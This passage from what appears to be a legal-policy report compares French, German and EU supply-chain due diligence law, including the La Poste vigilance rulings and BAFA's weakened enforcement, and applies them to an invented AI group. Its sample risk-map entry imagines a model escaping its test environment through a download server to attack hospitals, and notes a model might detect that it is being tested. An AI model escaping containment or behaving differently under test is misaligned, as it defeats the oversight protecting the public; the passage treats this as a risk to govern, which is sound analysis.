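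| Assessing subsidiaries and suppliers | Regular checks, based on the risk map | Checks in the company's own business and at direct suppliers, according to risk | In-depth assessment of the areas identified | French law, for subsidiaries |
| Prevention and mitigation | Suitable actions, which the company chooses | A list of measures, with a timetable for violations a supplier can't end quickly | Appropriate measures, and a remedy for harm the company caused | LkSG on detail, CSDDD on remedy |
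| Alert mechanism | A system designed together with trade unions | A complaints procedure for people affected and people who know of a violation | A complaints procedure for people affected, their representatives and trade unions | French law on design, LkSG on access |
| Monitoring | Track the measures and assess whether they work | Review the measures every year and after a significant change | Review at least every five years, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the measures | LkSG |

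The frequency of these reviews matters a great deal for AI because a developer might replace its models several times in the five years that the CSDDD allows between routine reviews. A more capable model would often trigger the extra risk analysis that the German law requires after a significant change in risk, but the French law has no such trigger.

The LkSG also requires the company to make someone responsible for monitoring its risk management. Senior management must ask about that person's work at least once a year, and the results of the risk analysis must reach the people who make the relevant decisions. The French law leaves all this to the company. An AI statute should follow the German example, because an engineer in the Gulf who finds a fault may have no regular contact with the parent's board.

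German law is the most specific about prevention too. It lists staff training, purchasing practices, contractual assurances and checks on whether suppliers keep their promises. A company has to end its relationship with a supplier only if the violation is very serious, the agreed plan has failed and no milder measure is available. French law requires "suitable actions", which leaves a company freer to choose its measures but less sure what a judge will accept.

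French companies must involve the representative trade unions before designing their alert system. The German procedure must be open to people directly affected and to anyone aware of a possible violation, according to CSR in Deutschland's *Implementation by enterprises*. Both approaches could help an AI group. The French unions are those in the company that writes the plan, so engineers at a Gulf subsidiary might have no say in the design. Open access like Germany's would let them report an unsafe training run directly to the parent.

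France may have to change its version of the complaints mechanism when it transposes the directive. The European Union's 2026 amendments added the complaints mechanism, monitoring and reporting to the parts of due diligence on which national law may not diverge from the directive (recital 38). It is still uncertain whether giving unions a compulsory role in designing the mechanism counts as a divergence.

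### What La Poste put in its plan

La Poste has about 250,000 employees and belongs to the French state and a public financial institution, the Caisse des Dépôts. SUD PTT, a federation of postal and telecoms unions, gave it formal notice three times between July 2020 and May 2021, then sued it in December 2021. Much of the dispute concerned parcel delivery, where La Poste's subsidiaries Chronopost and DPD used subcontractors. The union pointed to strikes by undocumented workers at several depots. It argued that La Poste's vigilance plan did too little to prevent illegal work or to address harassment and psychological harm.

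The judges examined the plan for 2021, which La Poste published in March 2022. The plan sorted La Poste's risks into the law's three categories (human rights, health and safety, and the environment) and described each in a phrase or two. Its entry on discrimination only listed the possible grounds, such as age, gender, disability and religion. For French suppliers, La Poste relied on an assessment of 118 business sectors by AFNOR, the French standards body. Its purchasing department picked 11 of these sectors as especially risky, including delivery, cleaning and call centres, and the group's businesses added five more.

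La Poste scored each risk for likelihood and severity to get what it called the gross risk. It then adjusted for its existing precautions to get a net risk, and ranked the risks by that. La Poste rated the net risk from its own French operations as minor in all three categories, and the risk abroad as broadly under control. For French suppliers, it rated the risk as moderate in nine categories of purchases and minor in the rest.

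### Why the risk map was too general

In its *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023* (2023), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris held that the map did not meet the law's requirements, mainly because it did not show what in La Poste's business might cause the harm. Any large employer runs a risk of discrimination, but the judges wanted to know which features of the work made it more likely, such as the location, the type of contract, the size and resources of a subcontractor, or the physical working conditions.

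The judges also objected to ranking the risks by what remained after existing precautions. Suppose the invented AI group rates the escape of a model as critical before precautions and minor afterwards, while it rates accidents on business trips as minor both times. A map of net risks shows both as minor. Readers would not learn that the risk of escape is minor only while the precautions work, and the board would have no reason to check those precautions first.

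Another weakness of La Poste's scale was that its severity score counted damage to the company's own business, finances and image as well as harm to people. The judges quoted this without criticising it, but due diligence is about harm to others. An AI group should leave its own losses out of the score, because otherwise a model that embarrasses the company could rank above one that injures people.

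Because the map was vague, the rest of the plan did not follow from it. La Poste checked its subcontractors' drivers for valid licences and alcohol, but its map did not include the risk of road accidents. It was ready to ask even its smallest subcontractors about foreign workers' permits, although illegal work was not on the map either. The judges welcomed the driver checks but objected that nobody could tell whether La Poste was directing its checks at the most serious risks.

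La Poste appealed, arguing that a broad description covers every form a risk might take and that a detailed list of risk factors would reveal confidential information. In its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025), the Cour d'appel de Paris rejected both arguments. It accepted that a company need not publish every risk and can keep its map short, but it held that the map must identify the most serious risks precisely and separately from the measures already in place.

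### What the judges ordered

The Court of Appeal upheld all four orders that the lower court had made. La Poste had to:

- add a risk map that identified, analysed and ranked its risks;
- assess its subcontractors according to the specific risks on that map;
- add an alert mechanism after working on it with the representative unions;
- publish a genuine system for monitoring its measures.

La Poste already had an alert mechanism, so the dispute was about how it had involved the unions. The Tribunal judiciaire found that the company had shown them two slides about the mechanism at a meeting in July 2019. Before a meeting in February 2021, La Poste sent them a presentation with diagrams of the mechanism and little explanation. The court had no minutes of either discussion. The Cour d'appel held that the law requires an exchange of information and proposals before the company designs the mechanism,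 and that the company must prove it took place.

For monitoring, La Poste had published figures on sick leave, accidents, energy use, the share of women among its managers and much else. The appeal judges accepted that these showed trends in some areas, but found no explanation of what the vigilance measures had achieved. Sick leave might fall because of a new safety programme or a mild winter, and the absence rate alone doesn't show which.

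### What the judges refused to order

The union had asked for a list of La Poste's established suppliers, arranged by subsidiary, service and region. The Tribunal judiciaire refused because the list could include thousands of companies and reveal commercial secrets, and because La Poste could design suitable measures by classifying suppliers without naming them.

The court also refused to order specific measures against illegal subcontracting, psychological harm and harassment, but it criticised La Poste's existing measures. Some were too vague to evaluate, such as a guide on harassment that the plan mentioned without explaining what managers should do. Others were precise, including safety training for 7,230 managers and operational staff, and twice-yearly checks of subcontractors' documents in some subsidiaries. But these did not address a properly analysed risk, so the judges could not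 call them suitable.

The judges thought the law lets a court require suitable measures but leaves the choice of measures to the company and the people it consults. Their example was a clause that would automatically end a subcontractor's contract if it used illegal workers. According to a press report the union itself had submitted, some undocumented workers had stayed on at a site after the first subcontractor lost its contract. Ending the contract at once might therefore help less than a warning and a penalty, and the judges did not think it was their job to choose between them.

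The judges also rejected the union's request for an order to carry out the existing measures. La Poste had published no precise account of its measures on harassment and psychological harm, so they could not find that it had failed to carry them out. La Poste's poor reporting therefore protected it from a finding of poor performance, at least until it complied with the order to monitor properly. An AI law should avoid this by requiring the company to prove that it carried out each measure.

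The judges declined to impose the €50,000 daily penalty the union wanted, because La Poste had been improving its plan each year. Bounfour and Chatelain argue that the court did little more than order the company to obey existing law, and that this casts doubt on the usefulness of such orders.

SUD PTT did not appeal against the refusals, so the Court of Appeal did not review them. La Poste (2025) described the outcome as a "partial confirmation" of the judgment and said the Court of Appeal had substantially corrected the lower court's interpretation. That description overstates La Poste's success, since the company lost on every point it had appealed. Its only gain was a clarification that a company need not consult stakeholders when it draws up the risk map.

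### The standard that a plan must now meet

After La Poste, a plan should show what in the business causes each serious risk, how that risk ranks before any precautions, and which checks and measures deal with it. The company's later reports should explain whether those measures worked. Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025) likewise warns that monitoring with generic indicators unconnected to the mapped risks is insufficient.

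The Tribunal judiciaire allowed the company to keep a risk map with figures for each operating unit confidential, as long as the published version identifies the risks precisely. This matters for AI because a public account of exactly how a model might get out of its test environment could help someone who wanted to release it.

The Court of Appeal did not settle how to treat a severe but unlikely disaster, a problem that the amended Article 8 of the CSDDD also raises. The court called severity the decisive criterion, but its judgment and press release, *Premier arrêt au fond de la chambre 5-12 de la cour d'appel* (2025), also refer to the likelihood of harm. An AI group probably could not leave a mass-casualty risk off its map just because the risk was remote, since likelihood would then outweigh severity.

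### Duties of conduct

All three laws require a company to make a proper effort, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. French law refers to "reasonable" vigilance measures. German law requires due diligence "with the aim of preventing or minimising" risks, and the directive's recitals describe its main duties as obligations of means.

How much effort is enough depends on the case. The Bundestag set out the relevant factors most clearly in section 3(2) of the LkSG: the nature and size of the company's business, its ability to influence whoever is directly responsible for a violation, the violation's probability, likely severity and reversibility, and the company's own contribution to it.

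Under these criteria, a parent has to do a great deal about a dangerous training run in a wholly owned subsidiary, because the harm could be very severe and the parent can easily stop the run. It has to do less about a mine four contracts up the supply chain that supplies minerals for its chips, even if conditions there are terrible, because it has little influence over the mine's owner.

German law comes closer to requiring a result once a violation has occurred. A parent must always end a violation in its own business in Germany, and must usually end one in a subsidiary under its decisive influence. A similar rule would suit AI groups, since the parent cannot promise that a model will never behave dangerously but can normally shut it down when it does.

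Some people will find a duty of conduct too weak for risks as large as a mass-casualty attack, because a parent that takes every reasonable precaution has complied with the law even if 500 people die. Strict liability would instead make the parent pay whether or not it was careful. That may be a better way to compensate victims, but it does not by itself establish what a supervisor should check before anyone is hurt. A legislature could adopt both strict liability and a duty of conduct.

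### A risk-map entry for the Gulf subsidiary

The next table contains two possible entries for the same risk at the invented group's Gulf subsidiary. All the facts and figures in the table are invented. No court has yet judged a vigilance plan for AI training, so its verdicts are predictions based on the La Poste case.

| Item | Entry that would probably fail | Entry that should pass |
|---|---|---|
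| Risk | Cybersecurity and misuse of AI systems | During training, a model that can write and run code leaves its test environment and damages outside computers, such as a hospital's |
| Causes | Technical and human factors | Some training tasks reward the model for breaking into practice systems. The test environment can reach the internet through a server used to download software. Only two engineers are on duty at night |
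| Severity before precautions | Not stated | Critical: patients could die, and the model could attack many hospitals at once |
| Likelihood before precautions | Not stated | Probable: in 400 trial runs without the usual barriers, the model tried to reach an outside address in 6 |
| Risk after precautions | Minor and well controlled | Moderate, until the parent has tested the new barrier |
| Parent's power to act | The group expects all subsidiaries to follow its policies | Full: the parent owns all the shares, appoints the directors, pays for the computing and can order a halt |
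| Measure | Staff training and a group code of conduct | Cut the connection to the download server by 1 March. Have the parent's own security team try to break the barrier before each large run. Stop a run automatically if the model contacts an outside address |
| Indicator | Number of staff trained | Attempts per 1,000 runs, share of attempts blocked, and minutes from alarm to halt |
| Person responsible | Compliance department | The parent's head of AI safety, who can stop a run without the subsidiary's consent |

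The left-hand entry repeats La Poste's mistakes. It would fit any technology company, it gives only a net risk, and its indicator could improve every year while the model became more dangerous. The parent might have excellent security in practice, but nobody could tell from the entry.

The figures in the right-hand entry also help the parent decide what to do. Six attempts in 400 trials is a rate of 1.5%. If a full training run includes 10,000 tasks of this kind, the parent should expect about 150 attempts. A barrier that blocks 99% of them would still let through one or two, and a single one might damage a hospital. The parent might therefore decide that a better barrier isn't enough and that the subsidiary should run these tasks on computers with no outside connection.

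The trial figures may not be reliable for a new model, which may behave differently from the one the subsidiary tested and may detect that it is in a trial. The parent should update the entry before each large run, not just once a year, and state how confident its engineers are in the estimate.

The right-hand entry contains more than the French law strictly requires. The law does not demand a named person for each risk, for example, but without one, the parent and the subsidiary's managers could each assume that the other was watching the alarm. In the published version, the group could leave out the download server and the night staffing, but keep the description of the risk, its ranking and the general nature of the measures.

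The group would need separate entries for its other serious risks, including theft of the model and psychological harm to data workers. A few dozen entries of this quality would be more useful to a board than several hundred that nobody had time to investigate.

### Paperwork for suppliers

Critics of due diligence laws often complain that companies respond by producing documents. A company adopts a code of conduct, puts a clause in every contract and sends its suppliers a questionnaire, and the suppliers send similar questionnaires to their own suppliers. Each company has paperwork to show, but the people who work at or live near the last suppliers in the chain may be no safer.

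There is some evidence for this. Bounfour and Chatelain report that many French companies have relied on practices they already had, such as contractual clauses, outside audits and industry initiatives, and they warn of "cosmetic compliance". As litigators for Sherpa, they have an interest in saying so, but La Poste's plan supports them. It reported how many of the company's contracts contained a vigilance clause, how many suppliers the company had told about its assessment system, and how many questionnaires and audits it had completed. Nobody could tell from these numbers whether fewer people were working illegally.

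The laws themselves encourage some of this. The LkSG's list of preventive measures includes a contractual promise from each direct supplier to meet the company's expectations and to address them further along the chain. A large customer can easily get a small supplier to sign such a promise, whether or not the supplier can keep it.

EU legislators have accepted part of the complaint. Besides limiting what companies can ask of small partners, they no longer require companies to map their whole supply chain, according to the law firm Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*. The European Commission must also publish voluntary model contract clauses by 26 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Opens Consultation on CS3D Implementation Guidelines* (2026), one aim is to stop companies from passing their own obligations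 on to their partners.

Defenders of the French law can reply that courts now examine the substance of a plan, so a company can no longer expect to win simply by producing a long document with five headings. La Poste had questionnaires, remote document audits and site visits, and the judges still found its assessments inadequate because they were not based on a proper risk map.

That reply is only partly convincing, because the judges ordered La Poste to produce better documents. They checked whether the parts of its plan fitted together, which a court can do without knowing the postal business, but did not establish whether delivery workers were safer. A company could write a coherent plan and still carry it out badly, and the rulings contain little about how a claimant would prove that.

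This weakness would be more serious in AI. A judge can see that a delivery company has overlooked road accidents, but would need expert help to notice that a developer had forgotten to test for some dangerous capability. But a parent has much less excuse for relying on questionnaires within its own group. It can read the Gulf subsidiary's logs and send its own engineers to try to break the barriers, so it doesn't need to ask the subsidiary whether they are adequate. An AI law should require the parent to obtain such evidence for its gravest risks, and not just a subsidiary's written assurance.

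### What a group-wide plan would add to a safety framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks for their most advanced models by 2024, before the US state laws made such documents compulsory. These frameworks have generally named a few dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and described the safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself.

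In some ways such a framework is better than a vigilance plan. A threshold ties the precautions to what a particular model can do, so a new model can trigger stronger safeguards mid-year. OpenAI's 2025 version also provided for separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, which keeps the danger distinct from the precautions, much as the La Poste judges wanted. An AI group should build its framework into its vigilance plan rather than write a second, more general account of the same risks.

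The plan would cover a wider range of harms than the frameworks, which concentrate on catastrophes and do little for a data worker with psychological injuries or a journalist whom the police track with the group's model. Because the French law sets no minimum number of victims, the plan would also cover an attack on a single hospital, which can fall below the state laws' threshold for catastrophic risk.

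The plan would also cover how the group's companies relate to one another. A framework usually describes what "the company" will do, which is unclear when several companies divide the work of training, testing and selling the model, as in the invented group. The plan would have to record what power the parent has over each training run and who at the parent uses it. If the parent then told the subsidiary to skip a test, it would be departing from its own plan as well as the subsidiary's framework.

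People outside management would also have more influence. The group would have to design its alert mechanism with any unions it has, and publish evidence of whether its measures worked. The parent should receive complaints about a subsidiary's managers directly, even if a developer objects, as La Poste did, that it already has a whistleblowing channel. A channel run by the Gulf subsidiary would be of little use to an engineer complaining about its managers.

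The most important addition would be an outside standard for the plan's contents, which the state laws lack. Under the French law, a judge can find that a plan identifies the wrong risks or that its measures are too vague, even if the company has followed the plan exactly. The judge would still leave the choice of safeguards to the company, as in La Poste, so the group's engineers would remain mostly free to decide how to make a model safe.

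## Supervision and fines by a public authority

French courts can act only when somebody sues, which helps explain why they have heard so few vigilance cases. Germany gave enforcement of the LkSG to a public authority, BAFA, which carried out 851 checks in 2024. An authority can demand a company's documents before an accident happens, and it doesn't need a claimant who can afford a lawyer. But BAFA answers to the economics ministry, which told it in September 2025 to stop using some of its main powers, although the law granting them was still in force.

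### What BAFA can do

The LkSG, as the Bundestag passed it in 2021, requires each company to publish a yearly report on its due diligence and submit it to BAFA, which must review it. BAFA also checks companies on its own initiative. It may select a company because of the risks in its business, without suspecting a particular breach, or follow up on a tip or a press report. People can also ask BAFA to act if they can show in some detail that a company's breach of duty has violated their rights or is about to.

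During a check, BAFA can summon people, enter the company's premises and demand documents. It can give the company three months to submit a plan for correcting a breach, or order specific steps. If the company ignores an order, BAFA can impose a penalty payment of up to €50,000, which would be a minor expense for a large AI developer.

Fines can be much larger. A company with average annual turnover above €400m can be fined up to 2% of that turnover if it fails to take remedial action over a violation. The Act averages turnover over the last three years and includes all companies worldwide that operate as one economic unit, whereas the AI Act leaves open whose turnover counts. For other serious breaches, the Act sets a maximum of €800,000 or €500,000, which a general German rule on corporate fines multiplies by ten.

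German public bodies should also exclude a company from their contracts for up to three years after a large enough fine. For an AI developer that sells to governments, this could cost more than the fine. If the invented group earned €100m a year from public bodies in Germany, a three-year exclusion would cost it €300m in revenue, about six times the largest fine BAFA could impose.

### The record up to 2026

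The Act has covered about 5,200 companies since 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Implementation of the German Supply Chain Act*. The table combines figures from BAFA's report for 2024 with later ones from *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions from Green members of the Bundestag.

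| Year | Checks | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 851 on BAFA's own initiative | None since the Act took effect |
| 2025 | 308 risk-based checks opened, out of about 1,100 planned; 386 checks of all kinds completed by 1 October | 11 fine proceedings closed by 1 October |
| 2026, to the end of May | No new risk-based checks reported; 13 opened after tips; 204 completed | 3 fine proceedings closed since 1 October 2025 |

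The government did not say whether any of the 14 closed proceedings ended in a fine.

BAFA kept finishing old cases at nearly the same rate, about 43 checks a month in the first nine months of 2025 and about 41 a month over the next eight, but it had almost stopped opening new ones on its own initiative. Of the 164 risk-based checks it completed between January and May 2026, 103 ended with official advice to the company and 14 with the finding of a violation.

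BAFA received 290 complaints in 2024 and 137 applications between 1 January and 25 June 2026, about the same yearly rate if the two counts are comparable. During the 2026 period, it opened 85 checks in response to applications but completed only three.

BAFA rejects many complaints without investigating them. Pitz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum 16. Bericht der Bundesregierung über ihre Menschenrechtspolitik*, reports that half of the complaints and tips in 2023 were inadmissible, as were 266 out of 314 (85%) in 2024. Pitz is a lawyer at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which helps people bring these complaints. She blames a lack of information, since BAFA publishes no list of the companies covered and a worker abroad may not know which German company buys the goods. Some complaints probably had nothing to do with the Act, but if BAFA rejects 85% of them, it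 is at least explaining its procedure badly.

Pitz also finds BAFA too lenient. In one case she describes, BAFA closed a check without speaking to the people affected, although press reports had named them. But BAFA can get results when it presses a company. In 2023, lorry drivers from Georgia and Uzbekistan who were on strike in Hesse received their unpaid wages after BAFA intervened.

### The complaint against IKEA and Amazon

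In April 2023, ten years after the Rana Plaza collapse, the Bangladeshi union National Garment Workers Federation filed the first complaint under the LkSG, with support from ECCHR and the women's rights organisation FEMNET. The union represented workers at factories that supplied IKEA and Amazon. According to ECCHR, it had found safety defects in the factories that March. The complainants argued that the two companies had not monitored the factories properly. They also objected that, despite repeated warnings, neither company had signed the International Accord, which succeeded a fire and building safety agreement made after the Rana Plaza disaster.

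For a long time, BAFA refused to give complainants the usual rights of parties to an administrative procedure, such as the right to see the file. Pitz notes that it dropped this position in 2024 under pressure from complainants. *Wirtschaftsministerium sabotiert Lieferkettengesetz*, an article in the newspaper taz, reports that when ECCHR and FEMNET obtained the file in September 2025, they learned that BAFA had closed their case ten months earlier, in November 2024. The case had taken about 19 months.

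BAFA closed the complaint against IKEA and Amazon without fining either company. Its annual reports mostly describe its procedure in general terms, so a German company learns very little from a complaint against a competitor. This case, for example, gave other clothing companies little guidance on whether the Act obliges them to join the Accord. In France, companies can read the La Poste judgments and correct their own plans.

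Later complainants have had similar trouble. In November 2025, Brown Matloko complained about safety at a South African platinum producer that supplies the chemical company BASF. When he asked in March about the complaint's progress, BAFA replied that it could give no information and that its official language was German. Pitz told taz that in another case, BAFA had not decided after eighteen months whether the complaint was admissible.

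BAFA also treats an anonymous complaint as a tip, so the sender doesn't become a party to the case. That would be a serious defect in a law for AI groups, because the best-informed complainant is likely to be an engineer who fears dismissal. The authority should let such a person stay anonymous to the company and keep the right to follow the case.

### The bill of September 2025

On 3 September 2025, the German cabinet adopted a bill to weaken the Act until Germany transposes the CSDDD. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025) would abolish the yearly report, with effect back to January 2023, and keep the other due diligence duties. It would also cut the grounds for a fine from 13 to four:

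- failing to take preventive measures;
- failing to take remedial measures;
- failing to draw up or carry out a plan for ending or reducing a violation at a supplier;
- failing to set up a complaints procedure.

The first three would apply only to human rights risks, so BAFA could no longer fine a company for neglecting an environmental risk. The bill keeps the €800,000 maximum, the tenfold multiplier and the 2% rule.

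The government estimated that abolishing the reports would save companies €4.1m a year, or about €800 each across 5,200 companies. Reporting can lead to other costs, such as legal advice, but on the government's figures the report itself was a small burden.

For AI, abolishing the fine for a missing risk analysis would matter more than abolishing the reporting requirement. If the hypothetical parent never examined its Gulf subsidiary's training runs, it would still break the law, but BAFA could not fine it for that. To impose a fine, BAFA would have to identify a particular risk and show that the parent had failed to act on it, which is much harder when the parent has produced no analysis.

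The Bundestag held its first reading on 16 January 2026 and had not voted by 19 August. In July, the coalition parties agreed to implement the EU rules in autumn 2026. This would probably also bring the Act's scope closer to that of the EU rules, which is narrower.

### Applying a bill as if it were law

On 26 September 2025, before the vote, the economics ministry instructed BAFA, with the labour ministry's agreement, to stop reviewing company reports and to restrict fines to serious allegations. According to heise online's *Ministry of Economic Affairs effectively abolishes supply chain law*, BAFA was to be "cautious and company-friendly". BAFA announced in *Reporting obligation* that it would stop the reviews immediately and expected the amendment to take effect in early 2026. It had planned to begin the reviews on 1 January 2026, so they never started.

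According to Pitz's analysis of the wording, under the instruction BAFA must not open or continue proceedings on the nine grounds that the bill would remove. On the other four, BAFA must use "very restrictive" discretion and may consider a fine only as a last resort, after a serious human rights violation has occurred.

She thinks the ministries can arguably defend the part about the nine grounds, because German authorities have wide discretion over whether to pursue regulatory offences. The order to stop reviewing reports looks unlawful to her, because the Act requires BAFA to review them. She also objects that neither the Act nor the bill makes a fine depend on a violation that has already occurred. Although her organisation is involved in several complaints, her argument on the last two points seems strong.

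That last condition would be especially harmful in an AI law. If the authority discovered that the Gulf subsidiary was training a dangerous model without a working barrier to the internet, this instruction would prevent it from fining the parent until the model had attacked somebody.

The ministry defends the instruction as a way to avoid legal uncertainty during a long legislative procedure. A spokesman told taz that it had used its discretion under existing law so that BAFA could prepare for the coming changes, and that this gave companies quick relief and a basis for planning. This argument has some merit, since it would be odd to fine a company for a missing report if the Bundestag were about to abolish the duty retroactively. But the argument depends on the Bundestag passing the bill soon, and almost eleven months later it had not voted.

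### Moving the staff

In August 2026, *Reiche und die Lieferketten*, a long investigation by the public broadcaster ZDF, reported that BAFA's supply chain department had 101 posts, of which 83 were filled, but only 38 of its staff worked on supply chains. Two people were running its eight units, and the agency's vice-president had been standing in as head of department for more than two years.

The government gave a similar answer a month earlier, counting 40 people working on the Act and 43 with other duties. BAFA had lent 19 of the 43 to the subsidy programme for electric cars and the other 24 to various economic and energy programmes and its central administration. If 40 people supervise 5,200 companies, each is responsible for an average of 130.

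The German government said that BAFA itself decided to move these employees, only informed the ministry, and still performs all its statutory tasks. The government also denied taking any steps to weaken the complaints procedure. But ZDFheute obtained an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of the department's staff elsewhere. The government had also stated in its bill that abolishing the reports would not reduce BAFA's staffing needs, so the coming change in the law does not explain the transfers.

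FEMNET's *Pressemeldungen* reports that insiders told ZDF of pressure from above to close cases quickly, leave violations unpunished and avoid investigating new complaints. Anonymous sources may exaggerate, and BAFA did open 85 checks on applications in the first half of 2026. The rest of their account fits fairly well with the official figures, in which old cases closed at the usual rate and BAFA started hardly any new checks on its own initiative.

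Weak enforcement also affects companies that BAFA never contacts. Germanwatch and Misereor's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 experts from unions, companies, associations and campaign groups. Those involved in implementing the Act agreed that years of debate about weakening it had slowed companies' work. Some companies had already cut posts and paused measures in their supply chains. Both organisations support strong due diligence laws, and 21 interviews cannot show how common such cutbacks are. Still, cutbacks are a plausible response to a law the government has promised to replace.

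### Supervisors under the CSDDD

The CSDDD requires each member state to name at least one supervisory authority and give it adequate powers and resources. The authority must be able to demand information, investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, order a company to end a breach, and impose fines. It can also take interim measures when severe and irreparable harm is imminent. This may be the most useful power for AI, since an authority could order a parent to suspend a training run during an investigation. Complainants with a legitimate interest must be able to challenge the authority's decisions in court.

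Article 24 requires the authority to be legally and functionally independent and free from direct or indirect outside influence. It expressly mentions influence from companies and market interests, but not from ministers. Germany could therefore argue that ordinary ministerial supervision is still allowed. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 2010, when it held that German state governments could not supervise data protection authorities. But the data protection directive required "complete independence", a stronger phrase. If Germany gives the new supervisory role to BAFA, an instruction like the one of September 2025 might come before the same court.

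The original directive required each country to set its maximum fine at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide net turnover. Under the 2026 amendments, no country may set it above 3%. A government that wants stronger deterrence for AI developers would need a separate AI law.

### The largest fine for the invented group

The next table assumes that the group's turnover was €2.4bn in each of the relevant years and that a euro is worth $1.15.

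| Law | Calculation | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| LkSG, no remedial action over a violation | 2% of €2.4bn | €48m |
| LkSG, no preventive measures | €800,000 × 10 | €8m |
| LkSG, no risk analysis | €500,000 × 10 | €5m, or nothing under the bill |
| CSDDD before amendment | At least 5% of €2.4bn | €120m or more |
| CSDDD now | 3% of €2.4bn | €72m |
| EU AI Act | 3% of €2.4bn, or €15m if higher | €72m, but perhaps €15m if the provider is a small subsidiary |
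| California, SB 53 | $1m per violation | €0.9m per violation |
| New York and Illinois | $1m, then $3m per later violation | €0.9m, then €2.6m |

The LkSG figures apply only if the parent is in Germany, and the current CSDDD figure only if it is outside the EU. Under the directive, an American parent could therefore face a fine of €72m for conduct that would bring an otherwise identical European parent no fine. Under the original directive, both would have risked at least €120m.

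The largest German fine is about a week's turnover for the group. A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. Suppose the group can earn an extra €60m by skipping a month of safety tests and launching early. A €48m fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. A €72m fine would deter it only if the group put the chance of paying above 83%, and BAFA's figures give a company no reason to expect a chance close to that.

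Raising the maximum fine would help, but giving the authority the power to make the group run the tests before the launch would probably help more. The authority can use that power only if it knows what the group is doing.

### Staff who can test a model

BAFA's supply chain department had four lawyers in June 2026 and only ten employees in the highest civil service grade. Since late 2024, its routine checks have focused on companies' risk analyses and policy statements. An authority for AI groups would also have to judge whether 400 trial runs are enough to show that a model will stay in its test environment, and would need staff who could repeat the trials.

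That does not require a large staff. If a law covered ten AI groups, an authority with 40 specialists would have four for each group, whereas BAFA has one employee for every 130 companies. Recruiting the specialists would be difficult because developers can usually pay more than the civil service. A legislature could let the authority pay above the normal scales and hire outside testers who have no current contract with the group under investigation.

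The authority could be funded by a levy on the groups it supervises, with the money reserved for supervision. A ministry could then not lend half of the authority's testers to a subsidy programme. Critics may object that a levy makes the authority depend on the companies it checks. Fixing the rate in the statute would reduce that danger, since a company could not threaten to withhold payment.

### Protection from ministerial instruction

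A statute could prohibit ministers from telling the authority which cases to open, close or penalize, and from suspending any power the legislature has not repealed. It could also give the head of the authority a fixed term and require a minimum number of checks. For AI, a reasonable minimum would be one full check of each group every year and another before any training run above a set size.

The objection to making a regulator independent of ministers is that voters can't remove it. Germany's coalition had announced in its April 2025 agreement that it would restrict sanctions, so the ministry could claim a democratic mandate for its instruction to the regulator. But the coalition also had a majority in the Bundestag and could have changed the law after a public debate. An AI law could let ministers set general priorities if they publish them and consult parliament first. Urgent orders to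 stop a dangerous run should stay with the authority, because a government may have invested in the developer or be anxious to keep it in the country.

A parliament could still weaken an independent authority by cutting its budget. The German government has said that BAFA's supply chain department is not exempt from general staff cuts. If the statute set a minimum budget, parliament would at least have to vote openly to reduce it.

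### Records in a foreign subsidiary

The LkSG gives BAFA some access to a foreign subsidiary's records. A company must give BAFA any information and documents about its affiliated companies and suppliers that it holds or can obtain under existing contracts. BAFA can also enter offices in Germany, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in the Gulf without the host state's consent. The CSDDD provides for cooperation between authorities within the EU but does not remove this limit.

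In the invented group, the obvious way for an authority to get the Gulf subsidiary's training logs, test results and accident reports is through the parent, which can order the subsidiary to hand them over. An AI law should expressly require the parent to give that order, instead of relying on contracts that the group may never have written. The parent should also keep an up-to-date copy of the most important records in its home country, because somebody may have deleted the originals by the time an authority requests them after an incident.

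The Gulf state might cite national security to forbid the subsidiary from exporting some of these records. The home authority cannot override that law, but it can regulate the parent's response. A sensible rule would require the parent to warn the authority before training starts if it expects such a restriction, and to arrange an on-site inspection by experts whom both governments accept. If the Gulf state also refused the inspection, the authority should be able to forbid the parent from paying for the training run or using the resulting model.

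## Court orders and damages against the parent

A government minister can tell an authority like BAFA to be lenient with companies, but cannot give the same instruction to the judges who enforce the French vigilance law. Nobody won damages under that law until March 2026, nine years after Parliament passed it, and the workers who won received €8,000 each.

### Two kinds of court action

Before asking a court to order a company to comply, a claimant must send the company a formal notice explaining which vigilance duties it is neglecting. The company then has three months to comply. If it doesn't, anyone with a legitimate interest can ask the court for an order, and the court can attach a penalty for each day of delay. The claimant can also ask the court's president for the same order in summary proceedings, which are faster but examine the case less fully.

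In December 2026, Boursorama's *Devoir de vigilance : l'agro-industriel Roullier mis en demeure* (2026) reported that three associations had served formal notice on Roullier, a French agro-industrial group, over environmental and health risks from its activities around Gabès in Tunisia. If Roullier does not comply within three months, the associations can go to court.

A claim for damages needs no formal notice, as Gibson Dunn's *France* (2026) points out. But the claimant has to prove three things:

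- the company breached its duties under the vigilance law (fault);
- the claimant suffered a loss (harm);
- the company would have prevented that loss by carrying out its duties (causation).

### Why the Constitutional Council struck out the fines

Parliament had also provided for a civil fine of up to €10m, which a court could triple if the breach had caused harm. Opponents of the law referred it to the Constitutional Council, which can review a statute before it takes effect. On 23 March 2017 the Council struck out the fines because the law did not define the punishable act clearly and precisely, as the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man requires.

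The Council objected to general terms such as "reasonable" vigilance measures, and to broad, undefined references to human rights and fundamental freedoms. It also considered how many businesses and activities the duty covered, including those of suppliers. A company could not tell from the text exactly which conduct might lead to a €10m penalty.

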